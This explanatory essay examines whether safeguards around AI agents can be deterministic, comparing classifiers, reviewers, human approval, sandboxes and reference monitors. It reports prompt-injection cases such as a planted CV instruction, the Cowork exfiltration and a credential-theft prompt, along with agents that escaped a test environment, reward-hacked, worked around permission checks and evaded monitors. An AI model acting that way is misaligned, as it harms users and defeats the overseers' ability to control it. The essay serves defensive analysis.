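# Can any safeguard around an AI system be deterministic rather than best-effort?

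## What makes a safeguard deterministic

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an agent works through a task by repeatedly picking a tool and reading the result, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies connect agents to source code, customer records and payment systems, so they put safeguards around the agents.

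Some of these safeguards depend on a model's judgement. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, or they place instructions in the text it reads. Such instructions are called in-context safeguards, and the usual one is the system prompt, which sets out the agent's purpose and limits. Developers may also add a classifier, a model that scores how unacceptable a text or action is and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Other safeguards are hard controls, which are limits that code, hardware or wiring enforces outside the model, regardless of the model's output. Examples include a permission check in a payment service and an unplugged network cable.

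Many hard controls are sandboxes, environments that restrict what the code running inside them can reach. A container is a sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Egress controls limit which network destinations code inside a sandbox can reach.

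A deterministic safeguard blocks a specified class of actions for every possible input, as long as its stated assumptions hold. A best-effort safeguard blocks unwanted actions at some rate, but doesn't guarantee that it will block the next one. It is hard to say whether any safeguard around an AI agent is deterministic, partly because people use the word in two ways.

### Where the harm comes from

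Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, names three sources of harm from agents in its May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*. One is user misuse, in which someone tells the agent to skip a check they find annoying, run a destructive command they don't understand, or do deliberate damage.

Another is model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber-security agency, cited a small case from the news in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the classes but had not approved the method, and the assistant could not undo what it had done.

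Outside attackers are the third source. They typically use prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. The system receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream, and nothing inside the model firmly separates them.

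A safeguard that judges intentions may catch harm from one source and miss it from another. For example, a classifier that searches for intruders has little to detect when the harmful request comes from the legitimate user. A hard control can work regardless of the source. Anthropic points out that if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing in the sandbox can leak it, whether the cause would have been a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

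### Two meanings of one word

In ordinary computing, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) uses the term in this sense when it calls models non-deterministic because their behaviour "isn't always repeatable even with the same input". Later it describes model-based defences as non-deterministic and unable to provide absolute guarantees, as if the two were linked.

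Microsoft (2025) defines a probabilistic defence as one that may miss some attacks because of randomness in the system, and a deterministic defence as one that can guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed. Because the first definition is about a mechanism and the second is about a result, many defences could fit neither.

A classifier with fixed weights and no source of randomness gives the same email the same score every time, but nobody knows what score it will give an email that hasn't been tried. Repeatability even helps an attacker slightly, because a wording that gets through once will get through every time. Conversely, a system that behaves randomly in some ways can still enforce a limit on every request. If a payment service sends each request to one of two servers at random, and both servers refuse everything over $500, the limit always holds.

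Put more exactly, let G(x) be the safeguard's decision on input x.

- G is repeatable if, for each x, G(x) comes out the same on every run.
- G is deterministic in the sense that matters here if, given its assumptions, G(x) = block for every x in the forbidden class.

The first condition concerns repeated runs on the same input, while the second covers all inputs, including ones attackers haven't invented yet. From here on, "deterministic" always has the second sense.

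*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a model makes a poor gatekeeper: a model that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit, nobody can prove that it will always apply the policy, and attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Removing the model's randomness would not solve the last two problems.

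Ordinary code can have the same weakness. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) put what they call a deterministic gateway around a demonstration agent that handles refunds. One part of the gateway compares incoming text with a fixed list of five attack phrases and one sum of money, using no model and no randomness. The sample attack near the start of the article would still get past the list as printed, because it differs by a word from the nearest entry. The refund itself would then have to pass a separate check on the database command. David C warns against such lists, arguing that an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways.

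### Three grades of guarantee

A useful scale comes from Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, who rank guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios each one covers. An empirical guarantee covers the finite set of inputs that somebody has tested. A distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stipulated distribution, for instance requests that resemble those in training. A universal guarantee covers every value that the model could possibly emit as an action. Writing S(g) for the scenarios about which guarantee g makes a claim, they have

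S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal),

and usually each set is strictly larger than the one before.

The middle grade offers less protection than it seems to against an attacker, who chooses the inputs and has no reason to draw them from the stipulated distribution. Moon and Varshney put safety training in this grade, but only when its assumptions hold. They put attack exercises and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning in the lowest grade. In their view, no method that acts on the model itself can reach the top grade, because every such method depends on what the model happened to learn.

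Moon and Varshney also rate ordinary sandboxes as merely empirical. A sandbox is a hard control designed to hold against any program, but the evidence that it does so comes from auditing and testing, which can miss flaws. They cite one in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. The scope of a safeguard's guarantee is separate from the strength of the evidence for it, and a sandbox has a universal guarantee backed by empirical evidence. It counts as a deterministic safeguard under the definition above, but one of its assumptions is that the sandbox code has no exploitable flaw, and that assumption may be false.

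### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies from five countries describe a similar risk with a procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without setting off any alert.

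The company first adds a classifier for suspicious payments, which catches, say, 99% of forged invoices. A fraudster who sends a hundred different forgeries, each with an independent 1% chance of slipping through, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one paid. A fraudster who learns from the refusals will probably do better. This is why the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

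Next the company adds a few lines of code to the payment service, which refuse any payment above $500. The code compares the requested amount with the limit and never reads the invoice, so no wording in the invoice can influence it. If the model requests a payment of $501, the service refuses it, whether the model was deceived by a forged letterhead or misread a decimal point. Díaz and colleagues describe a rule with the same limit, which blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500.

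The same code will allow a hundred payments of $499, which total $49,900. The program enforces its rule perfectly, but the company wrote a rule against large payments when it wanted to avoid large losses. A cap on the daily total would close this gap, but it would also block legitimate invoices on a busy day, and $499 could still go to a fraudster. Some distinctions don't fit into a simple rule. Díaz and colleagues mention an agent that sends an email just after reading a document, which may be what the user asked for or may be theft.

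Anthropic encountered this problem in practice with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed network traffic only to approved destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Instructions hidden in a file got the agent to send a user's documents to the attacker's account on that service. The egress control allowed the transfer because the destination was on the list. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the engineers wrote. They now treat approving an address as permitting everything that anyone can do there.

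Even the narrow guarantee about $501 rests on assumptions. The trusted computing base is security engineers' term for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For the invoice limit, it includes the comparison itself, the operating system and hardware underneath, and the people who can edit the figure. The guarantee also depends on every payment going through this service. If the agent has a browser with the company's bank account open, it can make payments that the limit never checks. The amount compared must also be the amount the bank receives. If the code compares a figure that a model copied out of the invoice, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues regard the model's place in that base as the central difficulty with agents, and think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

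Four questions follow from the example, and they apply to every safeguard in the later sections.

1. Which property does it enforce? For the limit, that no single payment exceeds $500. That is much less than "no fraud".
2. Over which inputs? Every request that reaches the payment service, whatever the invoice contains.
3. What must people trust? The list in the previous paragraph, and for larger safeguards a far longer one.
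4. How has it held up in incidents, tests and vulnerability records? An invented limit has no record, but some comparable safeguards have a good one. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, which stops the database from ever treating typed text as a command, regardless of what the text is. By David C's account such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

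### Three positions

Much of the guidance from 2025 and 2026 favours relying on hard boundaries, though to varying degrees. In May 2025, Díaz and colleagues proposed combining coded rules with model-based defences, and considered neither sufficient alone. In June, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They accept that such an agent can no longer take on arbitrary tasks. In July, Microsoft stated a preference for "hard guarantees" but conceded that they are not always available. For example, nobody knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically, so the company blocks some of the known routes for stealing data.

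By December 2025 David C was urging designers to focus on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what a system can do, because he considers language models "inherently confusable". He suggests that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. In May 2026 Anthropic advised containing the agent's environment first and steering the model second, because any probabilistic defence will miss some cases and something else must catch them.

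The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies are more cautious. They recommend constraints that agents cannot override, along with anomaly detection, machine-learned filters and a second agent that checks the first, but they do not rank these safeguards. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests that they do not think the safeguards are enough.

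A second camp doubts that hard boundaries are deterministic. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes after a test in August 2026 that nobody can still assume an ordinary virtual machine will hold a sufficiently capable agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute saw a model find an unintended way out of a container setup that a security-conscious team had designed. If every boundary has bugs, then boundaries also have a miss rate, though an unknown one, and safety is always a matter of probability. In an article that Willison quotes, The Economist argued that engineers who build software on language models should work with tolerances and redundancy, much as Victorian engineers overbuilt because they could not be sure of their iron.

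Willison rejects the comparison for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. He prefers to remove one of the abilities that an attack needs, usually the agent's ability to send data out. His objection also applies to boundaries. An agent that can discover zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them when they are exploited, will search a hypervisor for them just as a fraudster searches for inputs that get past a classifier. How much this matters depends heavily on the attack surface, meaning all the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach. A check that compares a number with 500 gives an attacker very little to search, while a whole operating system gives them a great deal. A correct fix to a boundary also closes that hole for every input, whereas a model trained to resist one wording may still fail on the next.

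The third position is that proof can remove the doubt for some components. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. Moon and Varshney argue that this guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it depends only on whether the running code matches the specification. They acknowledge that it leaves some gaps, including faults in the underlying operating system and hardware, actions that bypass the verified code, and policies that don't capture what their writers intended. For example, code proven to enforce the $500 limit would still allow the hundred payments of $499.

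## Instructions, training, classifiers and human approval

A clerk who saw a hundred payments of $499 leave the company in one afternoon would probably ask about them, even though each one is within the limit. Developers use best-effort safeguards to get similar judgement, because a model or a person can take an action's context into account, even in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. Both sometimes get it wrong, and published error rates vary a great deal with the test.

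### Instructions

Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, and both priority over anything they read in files or on web pages. This order is a learned tendency, and if the model departs from it, nothing in the prompt can stop the next action.

Instructions are popular partly because they are quick to change. When Claude Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of its chat service. Customers who use a model without that prompt don't get the benefit. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the chat service than through the API with no system prompt.

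OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly measures the effect of one instruction. OpenAI tested several of its GPT models as agents in realistic office applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. In half of the comparison, the agents' instructions also included a confirmation policy that told them when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase.

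| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's unwanted outcomes by more than half, and its unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Astra improved much less, probably because its training had already dealt with most of the behaviour the policy targets. Astra's data leaks did not fall. A purchase is an obvious point to stop and ask, but an agent may not recognise that it is leaking data.

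OpenAI reported a much larger effect in August 2026. The month before, agents running on two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured hacking ability, so OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products. Afterwards it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. The preliminary result was that with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), this tendency can drop to under 1% of the baseline, which came from agents with shorter, more generic prompts.

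That is a large improvement from a prompt and some ordinary software, though OpenAI changed both at once and didn't separate their effects. The result is also a ratio, so the remaining attack rate depends on the baseline. If the baseline model attacked outside systems in half of all runs, the improved rate could still be close to one run in 200, and a laboratory that ran 10,000 such tests might see up to 50 attacks.

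In September OpenAI went further and said it believed the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the incident. They may have, but OpenAI had switched them off because measuring what a model can do at full strength requires removing whatever restrains it, which leaves only limits outside the model.

### Training

Safety training changes the model itself. The developer scores the model's behaviour on many tasks and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In adversarial training, an automated attacker also writes jailbreaks, prompts designed to get help the model would normally refuse, and the developer trains the model to resist them.

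Training a model to refuse can work very well. On a fixed set of biology jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. On jailbreaks for cyber-attacks, the figures were 59% and 91.5%. OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models, which helps explain Sol's low scores. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's resistance seems to extend beyond the attacks it was trained on. About one in twelve cyber jailbreaks still worked on Astra when it was tested without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products.

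Training can also teach an agent to cheat, because cheating sometimes earns a good score. While investigating the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found a training task in which an agent exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that did most of the damage.

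OpenAI's training for Astra penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. To test whether the effect of this training generalised, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Another OpenAI test supports this caution. When agents met an access error or a warning during office work, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

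### Classifiers

If s(x) is the score that a classifier gives input x, and t is its threshold, the classifier can go wrong in two ways:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs with s(x) < t.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs with s(x) ≥ t.

Lowering t trades misses for false alarms. To reduce both at once, the developer needs a better scoring model.

Input classifiers score what goes into the model, such as a user's request or a web page, and output classifiers score what comes out. For Astra, OpenAI also uses classifiers on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it writes. If the activations suggest harmful content, the system pauses the response to run a separate check on the text. All conversations also go through a fast classifier that flags anything related to biology or hacking. A slower reasoning model then checks the flagged material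 and blocks high-risk responses.

Some errors remain at any threshold, because a defender and a criminal can send the same request. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers should always block requests at one extreme, such as ransomware, and allow those at the other, such as debugging. Jobs like testing a company's defences by breaking in fall between the two. Whether that is a crime depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, which the text may not show.

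To handle doubtful cases, Anthropic sets its classifiers' threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's classifiers and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the bypass only let through requests within the safety margin, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The company considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model.

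Such a margin affects some users more than others. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without the system handing any request to a less capable model. People who work close to the forbidden subjects fared much worse. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic has since narrowed its biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the new model's classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

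OpenAI gave a similar warning before it released Astra, telling users that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested the model with its safeguards, and OpenAI published the results. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99% for Sol. These figures combine the model's own refusals with its classifiers' blocks, so they don't isolate the effect of moving a threshold, but they fit the usual trade-off, in which stopping more misuse also blocks more legitimate requests.

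The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 100 out of 100,000 biology requests were harmful, then at SecureBio's rates Astra's safeguards would stop about 83 of them and refuse about 4,700 harmless requests. Sol's would stop about 66 and refuse about 1,000 harmless ones. Astra's would therefore stop about 17 more harmful requests but refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones, and around 98% of the requests Astra's refused would be harmless.

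For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's agent uses tools, at what it describes as a "significant compute cost". It gives no figure for the monitor, but says one measured portion of its automated jailbreak testing took about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but harmful actions may happen before it does. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

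### A model that reviews each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In a newer setting called auto mode, a second model makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. The second model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules and what the user asked for.

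The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain injected instructions. A separate classifier scans those pages and warns the agent if they look hostile.

The review has two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and the reviewer then reasons at length about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

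| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer check can clear an action that the filter flagged, but it can't catch one that the filter let through. It removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

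In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who tells an agent to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Auto mode did far worse on a harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, its first independent evaluation. The test used 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones, according to BestHub's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It missed some of the dangerous actions because agents can do damage through file edits, which the reviewer never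 sees. The reviewer also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

The results look better in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used a set that Apollo shared to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. Each of these rates describes one collection of cases rather than auto mode in general, and a company's own agents will produce a different collection.

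Anthropic also lists actions that the reviewer has stopped inside the company, and they are a good argument for having one. In one case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. A coded rule could stop every agent from assigning that role, but users sometimes want it assigned, so the safeguard had to interpret the request to determine that this user didn't. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule could block that site, but only if someone had anticipated that an agent might use it.

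Agents differ in whether they try to get round a block. When a similar reviewer in OpenAI's coding product refused an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of OpenAI's test runs at the model's highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying much the same command. Astra made no such attempt. During internal use, Anthropic has caught Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, working around classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases, together with those in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored.

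### Human approval

Asking a person may be no safer than asking another model, because people get tired of being asked. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew, an effect known as approval fatigue. By August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

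Most commands are harmless, and even a careful reviewer would approve those, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which part of their behaviour the experiment measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

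The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how well people perform. Auto mode also handles clear danger far better than danger that lies in an ambiguous request, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Still, its data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may reflect differences in users or work.

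People do object when they are asked a meaningful question. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A developer can tell whether a plan is what they wanted, but one of dozens of shell commands in a day means little on its own, and an office worker who doesn't program may be unable to judge any of them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because auto mode relies on classifiers and doesn't eliminate the risk.

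### When the harmful request comes from the user

In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, which they did. The prompt looked like a list of routine setup steps, but it included an instruction for Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

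Classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Defences against prompt injection look for a mismatch between what the user wants and what the agent is doing, and there was none here because the instruction to send the credentials came in the user's own message. Most of the other safeguards that rely on judgement have the same weakness. Training and system prompts steer the model towards doing what its user asks, and auto mode's reviewer treats the user's messages as evidence of permission. Human approval wouldn't help either, because the attacker has just fooled the person who would give it. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

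The company's remedy is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach and to use an egress control that blocks the transfer regardless of intent. By August it had also given auto mode a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the reviewer should refuse even when the user asks for them. But the reviewer is a model and still has to recognise such a transfer, and its earlier version missed 5.7% of the synthetic thefts.

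### Repeated attempts

The sum for the hundred forged invoices applies to any best-effort safeguard. If each attempt independently gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of n does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier results. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate per attempt would give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, after 100 attempts. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that the attempts are not independent. Rounding could explain some of the gap, because a true rate of 0.06% would also round to 0.1% and give about 6%.

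The evidence is clearer for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Had the attempts been independent, success without safeguards would have been practically certain.

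This is probably because some situations give the attacker much more of an opening than others, and the published rate averages over them. After enough attempts, the attacker has broken most of the weak ones, and the curve flattens. In a constrained coding environment, the same Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. A company whose agent works in one of the weak situations is at greater risk than the average suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts.

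A per-attempt figure can therefore sound much more reassuring than it should. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injected instructions. OpenAI reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, but if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as in the first tests, attackers would succeed only 3.1% of the time over 15 attempts.

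Repeated attempts also raise the risk when there is no attacker. If a reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions and the misses are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one of ten such actions passes (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Auto mode limits this by falling back on the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Under the same assumption, an agent that kept trying would have about a 43% chance of getting an action through before it reached the limit of three. The misses probably aren't independent, because a reviewer that has misread the user's consent once may well misread it for the rest of the session. That would concentrate the misses in fewer sessions and make those sessions worse.

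Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, so it matters which system a test's attacks were designed against. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model. Training probably accounts for most of this result, since the success rate averaged only 0.09% even without auto mode. If the attempts were independent, 720 failures in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker making a hundred attempts would have roughly a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

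## Rules enforced by code outside the model

The $500 limit on invoice payments works only if every payment goes through the service that checks it and nobody can alter the check. Security engineers have a standard name for a check like this. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, called it a reference monitor. It decides whether to allow each access that a program attempts, and it has to meet three conditions:

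- Every access goes through it.
- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

### Closing every other route

In an AI agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe its working cycle. Let s be the current state of the system, t the tool call that the model requests, and Δ(s, t) the state that the call would produce. The policy Π marks each state "allow" or "block", and the monitor runs the call only if

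Π(Δ(s, t)) = allow.

Otherwise it discards the call and returns the reason to the agent. An injected instruction can change which call the model requests, but the monitor's decision on that call depends only on s, t and the policy.

The monitor can only enforce rules on actions that go through it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of actions that could bypass such a check in Claude Code. When a developer opens a folder of code, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. The folder may contain a settings file with commands for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking the question. An attacker who added a command to a shared project's settings could therefore run it on the computer of anyone who opened the project, even someone who only wanted to review a change and would have answered "no".

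The attacker didn't need to deceive the model, because the command ran before the model did anything. The other two flaws worked in much the same way, and all three had similar fixes. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

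Even a monitor that runs at the right time can check the wrong path. Claude Cowork lets its agent use only the folders that the user has chosen, but a link inside one of those folders may point to a file outside them. The code has to follow the link before it checks the path. Otherwise, the monitor approves the link's location inside the folder, and the operating system opens the file outside it.

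Tampering with the monitor is a particular worry with coding agents, since their job is to edit files and a monitor usually keeps its rules in a file. The monitor's rules and records must be stored where the agent can't write.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any monitor, however well engineers build it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a policy. A monitor like this knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if the policy has these features:

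1. Each run of the program either complies or doesn't, regardless of what other runs look like.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Any run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies with all three features are called safety properties, and each requires that something never happens. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor allows everything until the program reads a file, then blocks every attempt to send. One bit of memory, recording whether the program has read a file, is enough to enforce the rule exactly, provided that the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

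The $500 limit is a safety property. So is a cap on the daily total, though the monitor has to keep a running sum to enforce it. "The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet might still pay later. A monitor can stop an agent from doing things but can't make it complete its task. Some monitors can also insert or suppress individual actions, which lets them enforce somewhat more.

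A monitor can't enforce every safety property, either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for this service" has all three features, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing.

Confidentiality is the most important property for AI agents that these monitors can't enforce. A company may want an outsider to learn nothing about its customer records from the emails its agent sends. Whether an email reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor that sees only one run can't determine that. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce some other rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. Schneider points out that a stricter rule is always safe to substitute, since forbidding more runs can't violate a safety property. But a stricter rule also forbids harmless runs, and in the extreme case it forbids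 all runs.

A rule can also have the right form but be inexact because it relies on a model for its facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of a policy that blocks a call to an outside service if the call depends on a message containing confidential information. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message is confidential and a 25% chance that another is. The monitor uses a threshold of 50%, so it treats both messages as harmless and allows the call. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two events are independent (1 − 0.55 × 0.75), and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

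Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose that the monitor compute the worst-case risk over the agent's whole run and block the call if that risk exceeds a limit. This gives a proper upper bound on the risk, provided the classifier's error rates stay as they were in testing. The researchers assume that attackers can't affect those errors, which is a large assumption for text an attacker has written, because attackers get past a classifier by finding its errors.

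### The argument from undecidability

A more radical objection is that containing a sufficiently capable AI system is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem, for which Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

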